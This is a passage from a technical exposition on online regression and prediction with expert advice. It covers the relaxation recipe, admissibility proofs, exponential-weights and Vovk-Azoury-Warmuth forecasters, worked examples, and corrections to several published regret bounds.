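On day 6 of a ten-day game, for example, the forecaster fits five real outcomes, one hypothetical outcome for today and four invented ones. It does this twice, with today's outcome set to +B and then to −B, and its prediction is higher the better F can fit +B. If F contains a single function f, the other terms cancel and the forecaster correctly predicts f(x_t).

The fit is a convex problem when F is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two functions in F is also in F. For linear functions with weights in a ball, it is a least-squares problem in d variables with one constraint, which standard methods solve quickly. Other convex classes may be slow to fit because they need an enormous description. Some classes that are not convex can still be fitted quickly. One pass through a list of N experts finds the best expert, and a scan through the sorted inputs finds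 the best threshold function, even though no forecaster can guarantee low regret against threshold functions.

### Averaging over future signs

With 30 rounds left there are 2^30 sign sequences, about a billion, and each needs its own fit. Random sampling avoids most of this work. Assuming for now that the future inputs and means are fixed, the forecaster can draw m random sign sequences, compute a prediction from each with two fits, and average the results.

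Each draw gives a number in [-1, 1], because changing today's outcome from −B to +B changes the loss of any function in F by at most 4B. The average of m draws therefore has variance at most 1/m. If the opponent cannot see the draws before choosing y_t, the sampling error has mean zero whatever the outcome, and the expected square loss rises only by the variance. Over n rounds, this adds at most n/m to the expected regret. For n = 10,000, using 10,000 draws per round would add at most 1. That takes up to 20,000 fits per round, which is slow but feasible for a small least-squares problem.

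Rakhlin and colleagues consider a general game and assume that a subroutine supplies the worst tree. Drawing one random path down that tree in each round is then enough to keep the expected regret below the sequential Rademacher complexity, but this guarantee does not benefit from the curvature of square loss. The assumption is also strong, because finding the worst tree is the hardest part.

### The worst case over trees

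After round t, the tree of possible futures has 2^(n−t) − 1 nodes, and each node needs an input and a mean. Sampling works for an average but does not find a maximum, because a random path passes through only n − t nodes and the best choice at each node depends on what can happen in all the branches below it.

The means are easier to choose than the inputs. If the inputs are known and F is convex, finding the worst means and fitting a function to each sign sequence can be done in one joint minimisation, because the means and the functions appear inside the same squares. This problem is convex, but its size is exponential in the number of rounds left, because it has a separate function for every sign sequence. Choosing the inputs is usually not even a convex problem, because f(x) can depend on x in any way.

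If the loss has no curvature, the squared penalty disappears and the means average out to zero, as the 2015 paper by Rakhlin and Sridharan points out. A forecaster can do this by replacing the square loss with its tangent line, but it then loses the faster rates of square loss when the sequential entropy grows more slowly than β^(−2). With either loss, the forecaster still has to search over inputs.

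In binary classification, finding the worst case over trees can be much harder than fitting. When some function in F fits all the data, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension, the depth of the deepest tree on which F can match every path. *Deciding the k-dimension is PSPACE-complete* (Schaefer, 2000) proves that, for classes described by a circuit, determining this number is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A learner that makes the fewest possible mistakes on every finite class must therefore solve problems of that difficulty. Finding a function that fits the past data is only an NP problem, since a proposed function is easy to check.

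The gap remains when a finite class is given as a complete table of values instead of a circuit. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2023) discusses this case. A learner can find a function that fits by reading through the table, which takes time polynomial in the table's size. The known methods for computing the Littlestone dimension exactly take quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for a table of size n. For some infinite classes given by lists of programs, the standard optimal learner is not computable, although a computer can always find a fit by trying the programs in turn.

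Kozachinskiy and Steifer also study learners that know nothing about the class except what they learn by requesting functions that fit the data so far. Their method takes a majority vote over functions it received earlier, and each prediction takes time linear in the number of past mistakes. For classes of Littlestone dimension d, it guarantees on the order of 256^d mistakes, whereas the optimal learner makes at most d. They prove that no method limited to such requests can guarantee fewer than 3^d. This lower bound does not apply to a forecaster designed for a particular F, but it does show that a learner that has a fast fitting routine and ignores the tree cannot, in general, match the optimal mistake bound.

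### Which costs a problem removes

The entries below are for square loss unless the row names another loss.

| Feature of the problem | Worst case over trees | Average over signs | Best fit within F |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of N experts | Removed: a bound of order log N replaces it | Removed by the same bound | One pass through the list |
| Linear functions of d variables | Removed: an explicit formula bounds it | Removed by the same formula | Least squares in d variables |
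| Other convex F with a short description | Remains | Sampling | Convex problem |
| Neural networks | Remains | Sampling | Not convex, no general guarantee |
| Future inputs known | Inputs removed, means remain | Sampling | Depends on F |
| Future inputs drawn from a known distribution | Inputs become a second average, means remain | Sampling | Depends on F |
| Loss without curvature | Means removed, inputs remain | Sampling | Depends on F |
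| Inputs known and loss without curvature | Removed | Sampling | Depends on F |
| Last round of any game | Removed | Removed | Two fits |

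## The relaxation recipe for designing a forecaster

For a list of experts or for linear functions, an explicit bound can replace the search over trees. To yield a forecaster, the bound must hold after every possible history, and its values must be consistent from one round to the next. *Relax and Randomize* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2012) introduced the general procedure, and Rakhlin and Sridharan adapted it to online regression in 2014.

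### The procedure

A relaxation Rel assigns a number to every history, from the empty history h_0 to the complete game h_n. It stands in for the conditional value V(h_t). For square loss, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find a formula Rel(h_t) that a computer can evaluate and that is at least as large as the conditional complexity U(h_t).
2. Check the final round: Rel(h_n) must be at least − min over f in F of Σ_t (f(x_t) − y_t)².
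3. Check admissibility: for every history h_{t−1} and input x_t, there must be a prediction ŷ such that (ŷ − y)² + Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, y) ≤ Rel(h_{t−1}) for all y in [-B, B].
4. In round t, predict the ŷ_t for which the largest value of (ŷ_t − y)² + Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, y) over y is smallest.

Any candidate that passes step 1 also passes step 2, because U(h_n) equals minus the loss of the best function. The regret guarantee uses only steps 2 and 3, so a formula found by other means may lie below U. U is still a good starting point, because only the tree remains to be removed.

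A game with linear loss shows how this can work. In each round the forecaster picks a vector w_t, the opponent picks a vector z_t, both of length at most 1, and the loss is their inner product. Let v_t be the sum of the opponent's first t vectors. The best fixed choice in hindsight has loss −‖v_n‖, so the future matters only through how long this sum can become. Suppose the remaining vectors come from a tree and carry random signs. The cross terms then average to zero, and the expected squared length of the final sum is at most ‖v_t‖² + (n − t), whichever tree the opponent uses. This suggests

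Rel(h_t) = √(‖v_t‖² + n − t)

in which the whole tree has shrunk to the number of rounds left. The formula is admissible, and it starts at √n. The resulting forecaster plays −v_{t−1}/√(‖v_{t−1}‖² + n − t + 1), a form of gradient descent that sets its own step size. Rakhlin and colleagues carry out the same argument for other norms and arrive at mirror descent, the general family to which gradient descent belongs.

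### Why regret is at most Rel(h_0)

The proof uses the same telescoping sum as the guarantee for U. Adding the admissibility inequalities over all n rounds shows that the forecaster's total loss plus Rel(h_n) is at most Rel(h_0). By the final-round condition, the regret is then at most Rel(h_0). This bound does not depend on the data, so it is known before the first input arrives. Rakhlin and Sridharan stated it in this form in 2015. The 2014 version has an extra factor of 1/n on the right, which is a mistake because regret is a total there too.

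The proof works for any prediction that satisfies the inequality in step 3, not only the best possible prediction ŷ_t. If the prediction in round t misses the inequality by δ_t, for example because of rounding, the regret bound rises by the sum of the δ_t. Errors of 0.0001 per round therefore add at most 1 to the bound over 10,000 rounds.

Starting the same argument from a later round shows that Rel(h_t) is always at least V(h_t). The conditional value is therefore the smallest admissible relaxation, and every admissible relaxation gives an upper bound on the minimax regret.

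### Why only two outcomes matter

Step 4 requires finding the worst y in a whole interval. With the conditional value, the forecaster only had to balance the outcomes B and −B. The same is true for a relaxation if (ŷ − y)² + Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, y) is convex in y, because a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. This sum is often convex because relaxations tend to contain the negative losses −(f(x_t) − y)², whose −y² term cancels the y² from the forecaster's loss.

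Write R₊ for Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, B) and R₋ for Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, −B). Setting (ŷ − B)² + R₊ equal to (ŷ + B)² + R₋ gives

ŷ_t = (R₊ − R₋) / (4B)

If this number lies outside [-B, B], one of the two expressions is larger over the whole interval, and the best prediction is the nearer endpoint. The forecaster therefore clips the number to [-B, B].

Each round takes at most the time needed to evaluate Rel twice, and can take less because the terms in Rel that do not depend on the current outcome cancel in the difference. With other convex losses, the two endpoints still suffice if the loss plus Rel is convex in y, but in general the forecaster has to find the best ŷ by a numerical line search.

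### Checking admissibility

To check step 3 directly, one has to find a prediction that works against every outcome. The exchange of moves that bounded V_n avoids this: the opponent first announces a distribution for y, and the forecaster predicts its mean μ. The expected loss is then the variance, so the condition becomes

Var(y) + E Rel(h_{t−1}, x_t, y) ≤ Rel(h_{t−1})

for every input x_t and every distribution on [-B, B]. By the minimax theorem this is equivalent to the original condition, but it contains no prediction. With another convex loss, the smallest expected loss takes the place of the variance.

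When the sum in step 4 is convex in y, it is enough to consider distributions on the two points ±B. If the mean is μ, the variance is B² − μ², and the left side equals

B² − μ² + (R₊ + R₋)/2 + μ(R₊ − R₋)/(2B)

This is largest at μ = (R₊ − R₋)/(4B), which is the two-point prediction again. The forecaster predicts the mean of the distribution that would hurt it most. Substituting this μ leaves one inequality to check for each history and input:

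B² + (R₊ + R₋)/2 + (R₊ − R₋)²/(16B²) ≤ Rel(h_{t−1})

Given convexity, this inequality is always sufficient. It is also necessary whenever the prediction needs no clipping.

### A complete example

Let B = 1 and let F contain every constant function with a value between −1 and 1. The forecaster thus competes with the best single number in hindsight. Let S_t be the sum of the first t outcomes and Q_t the sum of their squares, and try

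Rel(h_t) = S_t²/(t + 1) − Q_t + 1 + 1/(t + 2) + 1/(t + 3) + ... + 1/(n + 1)

where the fractions after the 1 run out at t = n. The first two terms describe the past, and the fractions allow a little regret for each round still to come.

For the final round, the negative of the constant c's loss is 2cS_n − nc² − Q_n. Since 2cS_n ≤ S_n²/(n + 1) + (n + 1)c², this is at most S_n²/(n + 1) + c² − Q_n. The condition holds because c² ≤ 1.

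Convexity holds too. The −y² inside −Q_t cancels the y² from the loss, and the only square left is (S_{t−1} + y)²/(t + 1), which is convex. The two-point formula gives

ŷ_t = [(S_{t−1} + 1)² − (S_{t−1} − 1)²] / (4(t + 1)) = S_{t−1}/(t + 1)

This is the average of the past outcomes, shrunk slightly towards zero. It never needs clipping.

For admissibility, most terms in the single inequality cancel and leave

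S_{t−1}²/(t + 1) + S_{t−1}²/(t + 1)² ≤ S_{t−1}²/t

which is true because t(t + 2) is less than (t + 1)². The regret is therefore at most

Rel(h_0) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n + 1)

or about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds. The bound grows like log n, the general rate for a class with one parameter, and the forecaster only has to store one running sum and the round number. It is the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster for a single input that always equals 1. The example also shows that a relaxation may lie below U, because with n = 1 it starts at 1.5, whereas U starts at 3.

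### How the recipe can fail

When a bound is not admissible, the formula still produces sensible-looking numbers in [-B, B], but the guarantee may be false. This happened with the relaxation for N experts that Rakhlin and Sridharan gave in 2014 and repeated in 2015. It is B² log Σ_f exp(−L_f/B²), where L_f is the past loss of expert f, and they conclude that regret is at most B² log N. For B = 1, one round, and the two constant functions −1 and +1, this bound is log 2, about 0.69, but the minimax regret is 1, so no forecaster can achieve the bound.

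Checking admissibility shows the error. If y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its variance is 1. The relaxation after the round is log(1 + e^(−4)), about 0.02, so the left side is 1.02, which exceeds the right side, 0.69. The error in the published proof is to move an average over y inside a convex function and use the result as an upper bound, when it is a lower bound. The method still works if the weights fall more slowly with past loss, which makes the relaxation admissible but increases the constant in front of log N.

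Losing convexity causes a problem for the prediction rule. To obtain regret bounds that shrink when the best function has a small loss, Rakhlin and Sridharan multiply the forecaster's loss by 1 − α, for some α between 0 and 1, before comparing it with the best function's loss. The y² terms then no longer cancel, leaving −αy², which is concave in y, so the worst outcome may lie inside the interval rather than at an endpoint.

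For example, let α = 1/2, B = 1 and n = 1, and let F contain only the constant function 1/2. Predicting 1/2 guarantees that the modified regret is never positive. But balancing the outcomes +1 and −1 gives a prediction of 1, for which the modified regret is −1/4 at both of those outcomes but +1/8 if the outcome is 1/2. Searching over all y in step 4 fixes this. The search takes little computation because y and ŷ are single numbers, but the check in step 3 must also cover the whole interval.

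A bound can also be correct and convenient but too loose to give the right rate. The relaxation for constants in [-1, 1] remains valid if F contains only −1 and +1, but it gives a bound of order log n, while a weighted average of the two functions keeps regret below a constant. The gap can be wider in richer classes if the relaxation does not use the curvature of square loss or relies on a fixed net. This failure is easy to detect before writing any code, by comparing Rel(h_0) with the rate implied by sequential entropy.

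Finally, a relaxation can be admissible, keep the sum convex and give the optimal rate, yet still be useless because it is as hard to compute as the original problem. The extreme case is U itself, which has all three properties but contains the worst case over trees.

Binary classification with absolute loss and a class F of Littlestone dimension d is a less obvious case. Rakhlin and colleagues had difficulty "obtaining a concise algorithm" because of the worst tree, so they replaced it with a count of the ways functions can still behave on a tree. The resulting forecaster lists the sign patterns that F produces on the past inputs and weights each pattern by its past loss and by a count for the functions that share it. Its regret is of order √(d n log n).

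They point out that their method avoids running an exponential number of experts in parallel, as an earlier method had to. But the count requires the Littlestone dimension of each group of functions, which is hard to compute in general, so they assume an oracle supplies it. There can also be more than 8 trillion patterns with d = 5 and only 1,000 past inputs. The formula no longer contains the tree, but much of the computation the tree required remains in the oracle and in listing the patterns.

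### Potential functions and Vovk's methods

Researchers in online learning used the telescoping argument long before the recipe existed. They proved regret bounds with potential functions, which are functions of the history whose change from one round to the next controls the loss in that round. An admissible relaxation is a potential function in this sense. But researchers lacked a way to find good potentials, whose origin, Rakhlin and colleagues write, "has always been a mystery". They argue that good potentials are upper bounds on the conditional value, and support this by deriving several known methods from such bounds. These include exponential weights, mirror descent and follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to the past losses and then picks the best function.

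Vovk's aggregating algorithm also fits this description. For a finite class, its potential is (1/η) log Σ_f exp(−ηL_f), where η > 0 determines how fast the weights fall. Vovk calls a loss mixable at η if, for any weights on the experts, some prediction keeps this potential from growing when the loss is added. This is the admissibility condition for one particular relaxation. Rakhlin and Sridharan note that Vovk's theory is more general in another respect, since it also covers bounds in which a constant other than 1 multiplies the loss of the best expert.

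Vovk's second method for large function classes is defensive forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses ŷ_t so that a suitable function of the data and the predictions cannot grow, whatever the outcome. The one-round logic is similar to that of aggregation, but the regret bounds rely on the uniform convexity of the class instead of the size of a fixed net. Uniform convexity means that the midpoint of two distant functions in the unit ball lies well inside the ball.

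Vovk's two methods give different rates, and he asked whether a single view could explain both. Rakhlin and Sridharan offer the generic forecaster as an answer. Its regret depends on the offset Rademacher complexity, which one can bound using either property, so it achieves the better of the two rates. This answers the question for regret but not for computation, because Vovk's methods are explicit procedures, while the generic forecaster still requires finding the worst tree.

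### An objection from nonparametric regression

The first step of the recipe is the hardest, and for rich classes the user may be unable to carry it out. In *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression*, Gaillard and Gerchinovitz (2015) describe trying the recipe on Hölder balls, which are classes of functions with a given degree of smoothness, but say they "were not able to turn it into an explicit algorithm".

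The entropy bounds show why this is difficult. They bound the regret of the whole game by a single number, which is enough to establish the rate, but a relaxation must assign a number to every history, and these numbers must satisfy the admissibility condition from each round to the next. For N experts or linear functions, the relaxation depends on the past through a short formula, such as a sum of exponentials or a quadratic form. The chaining proof uses covers at many scales and gives no comparable formula.

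Gaillard and Gerchinovitz answered their own objection by building the chaining argument directly into an algorithm instead of using the recipe. The algorithm uses exponential weights at the coarsest scale and gradient-type updates at the finer ones. For p below 2, it attains the optimal rate if the entropy of a fixed net is of the same order as the sequential entropy, as it is for Hölder balls. The general algorithm is intractable for nonparametric classes, but for Hölder balls they give an efficient version whose regret is larger by only a logarithmic factor. Explicit forecasters with near-optimal regret therefore exist beyond experts and linear functions, but this work does not provide the missing relaxation. They left open how to obtain bounds in terms of sequential entropy, which can be much smaller than the entropy of a net.

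## A forecaster for a finite set of experts

The recipe works best for a finite list of experts. It gives a short formula, a regret bound whose constant cannot be improved for large N, and a running time proportional to N. The starting point is the potential function of exponential weights,

Rel(h_t) = (1/η) log Σ_f exp(−η L_f)

where L_f is the past loss of expert f and η > 0 is the learning rate. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so Rel(h_n) is at least minus the loss of the best expert, as the final-round condition requires. Before the first round every L_f is zero, and Rel(h_0) = (log N)/η. A larger η therefore gives a smaller regret bound, and the only question is how large η can be before the relaxation stops being admissible.

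### Proving admissibility

Let p_f be the weight exp(−η L_f) divided by the sum of all the weights, and write f for the prediction f(x_t). Admissibility requires that, for every distribution of y on [-B, B] with mean μ,

E[(μ − y)² + (1/η) log Σ_f p_f exp(−η(f − y)²)] ≤ 0

Moving (μ − y)² inside the logarithm and expanding the squares, as in the analysis of V_n, turns the left side into

(1/η) E log Σ_f p_f exp(2η(f − μ)(y − μ) − η(f − μ)²)

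The logarithm is concave, so moving the average over y inside it can only increase the expression. It then remains to bound the average of exp(2η(f − μ)(y − μ)) for each expert. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, gives E exp(s(y − μ)) ≤ exp(s²B²/2) for any s when y lies in an interval of length 2B. With s = 2η(f − μ), the total exponent for expert f is at most

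2η²B²(f − μ)² − η(f − μ)²

This is never positive if η ≤ 1/(2B²). Each exponential is then at most 1, the weights p_f add up to 1, and the logarithm is at most 0. Choosing η = 1/(2B²) gives

regret ≤ 2B² log N

The offset Rademacher complexity gave a weaker bound, 8B² log N, because its proof replaced y − μ with random signs of size 2B. This doubles the length of the interval and so quadruples the bound from Hoeffding's lemma.

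The loss plus Rel is convex in y, because the y² terms cancel and leave the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The two-point formula therefore applies, and with η = 1/(2B²) it becomes

ŷ_t = (B/2) log [ Σ_f exp(−ηL_f − η(f − B)²) / Σ_f exp(−ηL_f − η(f + B)²) ]

If there is only one expert, the ratio is exp(2f/B) and the forecaster predicts f. With several experts, the ratio lies between the smallest and largest of their values of exp(2f/B), so the prediction lies between their lowest and highest predictions and never needs clipping.

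The proof depends on the experts only through the numbers they announce in the current round. In *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994) point out that an expert could be another learning algorithm or a person with private information. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the experts' predictions during the game.

### Three rounds with three experts

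Let B = 1, so that η = 1/2, and let the experts always predict −1, 0 and +1. The outcomes are +1, +1 and −1. In the second round, the weighted sum is 1.386 for y = +1 and 0.639 for y = −1. The forecaster predicts half the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.39.

| Round | Weights of −1, 0 and +1 | Prediction | Outcome | Loss | Rel before the round | Loss plus Rel after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
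| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +1 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.61, 1 | 0.39 | +1 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.37, 1 | 0.59 | −1 | 2.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The last column is smaller than the one before it in every row, as admissibility guarantees. The forecaster loses 3.90 in total. The best expert, which always predicts 0, loses 3, so the regret is 0.90, below the guaranteed bound of 2 log 3, or 2.20.

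### What happens when η is too large

Rakhlin and Sridharan's published relaxation for N experts uses η = 1/B², twice the limit, and fails the admissibility check. Their bound of B² log N is false in the one-round game, where the corrected bound is 2 log 2, about 1.39.

The mistake affects more than the constant, because with η = 1/B² the forecaster itself can do badly. Suppose B = 1, two experts always predict +1/2 and −1/2, and the outcomes alternate between +1 and −1. The forecaster first predicts 0 and loses 1. It then predicts 0.33 and loses 1.77. Over the two rounds, the forecaster loses 2.77 and each expert loses 2.5. The experts' losses are then equal again, so the same thing happens in every later pair of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 1,361, while the stated bound is still 0.69. With η = 1/2, the forecaster's second prediction in each pair is only 0.22, and it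 loses 2.48 per pair, slightly less than either expert.

Some reasonable checks do not reveal the error. With η = 1/B², the forecaster still returns the expert's prediction when there is only one expert, and the bound has the right order in N. Two better checks are to try the smallest game in which the experts disagree and to look for the step in the proof that limits η. The published proof has no such step, so the same argument would prove that regret is at most (log N)/η for every η, however large, and therefore that regret is never positive. In the corrected proof, Hoeffding's lemma limits η.

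### Mixability and the best constant

The limit 1/(2B²) is not an artefact of Hoeffding's lemma. Suppose two equally weighted experts predict +h and −h, and y is +B or −B with equal probability. The left side of the admissibility condition is then

(1/η) log cosh(2ηBh) − h²

For small h this is about (2ηB² − 1)h², which is positive when η exceeds 1/(2B²). In Vovk's terms, the square loss on [-B, B] is η-mixable exactly when η is at most 1/(2B²). *AA for Packs*, a set of slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, gives the threshold for a general interval as 2 divided by the square of its length, which agrees with this value.

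For larger η, Vovk's aggregating algorithm has a weaker guarantee. Its loss is at most C_η times the loss of the best expert, plus (C_η/η) log N, where C_η is greater than 1. If the best expert loses a fixed amount per round, as in the alternating example, this bound allows regret to grow linearly with n.

Haussler and colleagues give a formula for the best constant c in the regret bound c log N under a general loss. For predictions and outcomes in [0, 1], c is 1/2 for square loss, 1 for logarithmic loss and 1/√2 for Hellinger loss, which compares square roots of probabilities. Rescaling [0, 1] to [-B, B] multiplies square losses by 4B², so the constant for square loss is again 2B². Absolute loss has no finite constant, and its regret must grow with √n.

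No forecaster can improve on the constant for large N and n. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, prove this with random experts and random outcomes. For square loss on [-B, B], the construction works as follows:

1. In each round, every expert independently predicts +h or −h at random.
2. A fair coin decides whether the outcome is +B or −B, so any forecaster has an expected loss of at least B² per round.
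3. An expert has an expected loss of B² + h², which is worse. But an expert that guesses the sign of the outcome correctly more often than not recovers 2Bh for each correct guess in excess of its wrong ones.
4. Among N experts, the luckiest has an excess of about √(2n log N).

The regret is therefore about 2Bh√(2n log N) − nh². This is largest at h = B√(2 log N/n), where it equals 2B² log N. Seeing all the experts' predictions before the game starts doesn't help the forecaster, because the outcomes are still coin tosses.

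The lower and upper bounds match only asymptotically. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal variables averages about 3.24, compared with √(2 log 1,000) = 3.72. With 1,000 experts, B = 1 and many rounds, the construction therefore forces a regret of about 10.5, while the upper bound is 13.8.

The hardest experts for the forecaster are those that disagree slightly near the centre of the interval. Haussler and colleagues show that the constant falls from 1/2 to about 0.41, or 1.64B² after rescaling, if the experts only predict −B or +B. With two experts that always predict −1 and +1 respectively, the regret therefore never exceeds about 1.14, however long the game. The minimax regret for three rounds was already 1.06.

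### Two simpler rules

A more familiar way to combine experts is to predict their weighted average, Σ_f p_f f(x_t). Kivinen and Warmuth analysed this rule in *Averaging Expert Predictions* (1999). The rule keeps the relaxation from growing if exp(−η(z − y)²) is a concave function of the prediction z, which holds when 2η(z − y)² ≤ 1. Since z and y can differ by up to 2B, η must be at most 1/(8B²), and the regret bound is 8B² log N.

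A forecaster that uses only the weighted average of the experts' predictions needs η smaller than 1/2. In an example from Haussler and colleagues, rescaled to [-1, 1], two experts predict −1 and 0.4 with weights 2/7 and 5/7, so the weighted average is 0. With η = 1/2, only predictions between about 0.047 and 0.087 keep the relaxation from growing. If the experts instead predict 1 and −0.4 with the same weights, the average is still 0 but the prediction has to be negative, so no formula that uses only the average can handle both cases.

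The other simple rule is to draw one expert at random according to the weights and copy its prediction. This gives up the benefit of curvature, as Rakhlin and Sridharan note. Losses range from 0 to 4B², and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected regret by

(log N)/η + 2ηB⁴n

The second term grows with n, so η has to be small in a long game. The best η gives a bound of 2B²√(2n log N), but setting it requires knowing n. Rakhlin and colleagues derive a version that sets a new η in every round by a one-dimensional search, with a bound twice as large.

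The last column of the table uses N = 1,000, B = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Prediction rule | η | Regret bound | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point formula | 1/(2B²) | 2B² log N | about 14 |
| Weighted average | 1/(8B²) | 8B² log N | about 55 |
| Randomly drawn expert | √(log N/(2n))/B² | 2B²√(2n log N), in expectation | about 740 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a forecaster with a better guarantee can still lose more on a particular sequence. In the three-round example, the weighted average with η = 1/8 loses 3.38 and the two-point formula loses 3.90, because the weighted average has moved less towards +1 by the last round, when the outcome is −1. If the last outcome had been +1, the weighted average would have lost 2.21 and the two-point formula 1.54.

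All three rules take about the same time to run, so the two-point formula's better guarantee adds almost no running time. The formula requires B as an input, but not n.

### Running time

The forecaster stores one number per expert, its past loss. In each round it reads N predictions, computes two sums and updates N losses, so time per round and memory are both of order N. A game with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds takes 10 million updates, which a laptop can do in about a second. In long games, weights can become too small for a computer to represent, such as exp(−5,000), and if every weight rounds to zero, the formula becomes 0/0. Subtracting the smallest past loss from every past loss before taking exponentials prevents this and leaves the ratio unchanged.

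Increasing the number of experts from a thousand to a million would raise the regret bound only from 14 to 28, but each round would take a thousand times as long. Combining simple choices can produce much larger sets of experts, and the forecaster can run on these only if it can compute the two sums without listing the experts. If a set lacks the structure to allow this, even an optimisation oracle cannot in general remove the running time's dependence on a power of N.

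### Sums over structured sets

The simplest useful structure is a product set. Suppose a utility has ten demand models and an expert assigns one of them to each hour of the day. There are 10^24 such experts. An expert's total loss is the sum of its losses in the 24 hours, so the exponential of the loss is a product, and

Σ_f exp(−ηL_f) = Π over hours of [ Σ over models of exp(−η × loss of the model in that hour) ]

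Only the factor for the current hour changes each round, and the other 23 cancel in the prediction formula. The forecaster therefore handles ten numbers per round, as if it ran a separate ten-expert game for each hour. The regret bound is 2B² × 24 log 10, or about 111 for B = 1.

Decision trees allow a similar saving through shared computation. Take a fixed binary tree of depth 7 with a constant prediction at every node, and let the experts be all the smaller trees obtained by cutting off branches. There are about 4 × 10^22 of them. Let W(v) be the sum of the weights of all the ways to prune the tree below node v. Either v becomes a leaf or both of its subtrees remain, so

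W(v) = exp(−η × loss at v) + W(left child) × W(right child)

where the loss at v is the total loss of its constant on all the inputs that have reached v. A new input passes through only eight nodes, and only their sums need updating. The regret bound is about 104 for B = 1.

When the best expert changes over time, the forecaster can be compared with a path, which is a sequence of experts that might follow one expert for 3,000 rounds and then switch to another. With N = 1,000 experts and n = 10,000 rounds, there are more than 10^66 paths with exactly ten switches. The forecaster can cover them by giving different paths different starting weights. If the weights add up to 1, the proof of admissibility still works, and the regret against a path with starting weight π is at most 2B² log(1/π).

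A convenient choice for π is the probability of the sequence under a simple random process that starts at a random expert and switches to another with probability α before each later round. The forecaster then doesn't have to list the sequences, because it can keep one weight per expert, equal to the total weight of all sequences that currently follow that expert. After each round it multiplies the weights by exp(−η × loss), as usual, and then moves a fraction α of each weight to the other experts in equal shares. Each round still takes time of order N. With α = 0.001 and B = 1, the regret against the best sequence with ten switches is at most about 310.

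In all three cases, each expert's prediction in a round comes from a single model, leaf or point on a path. The method fails when a prediction is the sum of several components. Suppose each expert selects a subset of d variables and predicts their sum. Squaring the error produces products of every pair of selected variables, so the exponential no longer splits into separate factors. The sum over the 2^d subsets then has the form of the partition function of an Ising model in statistical physics, and no efficient method is known for computing it exactly in general. Allowing arbitrary real coefficients makes the problem easier, because with Gaussian starting weights the sum becomes an integral with an explicit formula.

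## A forecaster for linear regression

Suppose that each expert is a vector f of d real weights that predicts the inner product f·x_t, and that every such vector is an expert. There are infinitely many experts, so a bound in terms of log N is useless. But square loss is quadratic in f, and quadratic functions are easy to maximise and, after taking exponentials, to integrate. Both operations lead to the same forecaster, which Vovk proposed in 1997 and Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth found independently.

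Because the weights can be arbitrarily large, the forecaster competes with linear functions that pay a penalty for their size:

penalised regret = Σ_t (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min over f of [Σ_t (f·x_t − y_t)² + λ|f|²]

Here |f| is the length of f, and the user chooses the constant λ > 0. If the penalised regret is at most R, the ordinary regret against any f is at most λ|f|² + R.

### The quadratic relaxation

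Two quantities summarise the past:

- the matrix A_t = λI + Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_s', where the prime turns a column into a row
- the vector b_t = Σ_{s≤t} y_s x_s

The penalised loss of f after t rounds is Σ y_s² − 2f·b_t + f'A_t f. It is smallest at f = A_t⁻¹b_t, the ridge regression solution, where it equals Σ y_s² − b_t'A_t⁻¹b_t.

The recipe starts from U, which also contains a tree of future inputs. Each future round j adds 2Bε_j x_j to the vector and x_j x_j' to the matrix. (Rakhlin and Sridharan treat the mean μ_j as an extra coordinate of the input, which the final formula drops.) Let M_j be the matrix after round j. The last sign ε_n appears only in the vector, so averaging over it removes the cross term and leaves an extra 4B² x_n'M_n⁻¹x_n. A determinant identity bounds this quantity:

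x_n'M_n⁻¹x_n = 1 − det M_{n−1}/det M_n ≤ log(det M_n/det M_{n−1})

Repeating the step back to round t + 1 makes the logarithms telescope, and the tree survives only in det M_n. If no input is longer than X, the eigenvalues of M_n add up to at most λd + nX². Their product is largest when they are all equal, so det M_n is at most D = (λ + nX²/d)^d for every tree. The result is

Rel(h_t) = b_t'A_t⁻¹b_t − Σ_{s≤t} y_s² + cB² log(D/det A_t), with c = 4

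The determinant grows with each input, and it grows most when the input points in a direction that earlier inputs have hardly covered. The last term therefore allows for new directions in later inputs.

The loss plus Rel is again convex in y_t, so the two-point formula applies. The log-determinant does not depend on the current outcome, so it drops out of the difference, and what remains is the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster:

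ŷ_t = x_t'A_t⁻¹b_{t−1}

The constant c has dropped out too. A smaller c that is still admissible would improve the guarantee without changing a single prediction.

### The regret bound by direct calculation

Let p_t = x_t'A_{t−1}⁻¹x_t, which is large when the new input is unlike the earlier ones. Let m_t = x_t'A_{t−1}⁻¹b_{t−1}, the prediction of ordinary online ridge regression, which fits the past data and ignores x_t until it has to predict. Adding x_t x_t' to a matrix changes its inverse in a simple way, known as the Sherman-Morrison formula:

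A_t⁻¹ = A_{t−1}⁻¹ − (A_{t−1}⁻¹x_t)(A_{t−1}⁻¹x_t)'/(1 + p_t)

It follows that

- ŷ_t = m_t/(1 + p_t)
- x_t'A_t⁻¹x_t = p_t/(1 + p_t)
- b_{t−1}'A_t⁻¹b_{t−1} = b_{t−1}'A_{t−1}⁻¹b_{t−1} − m_t²/(1 + p_t)

Now let W_t = b_t'A_t⁻¹b_t − Σ_{s≤t} y_s², which is minus the smallest penalised loss after t rounds. Substituting b_t = b_{t−1} + y_t x_t and using the three facts gives

(ŷ_t − y_t)² + W_t − W_{t−1} = y_t² p_t/(1 + p_t) − p_t ŷ_t²

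The terms in y_tŷ_t cancel, which is why this forecast works so well. Since W_0 = 0, adding up the rounds gives an exact formula for the penalised regret:

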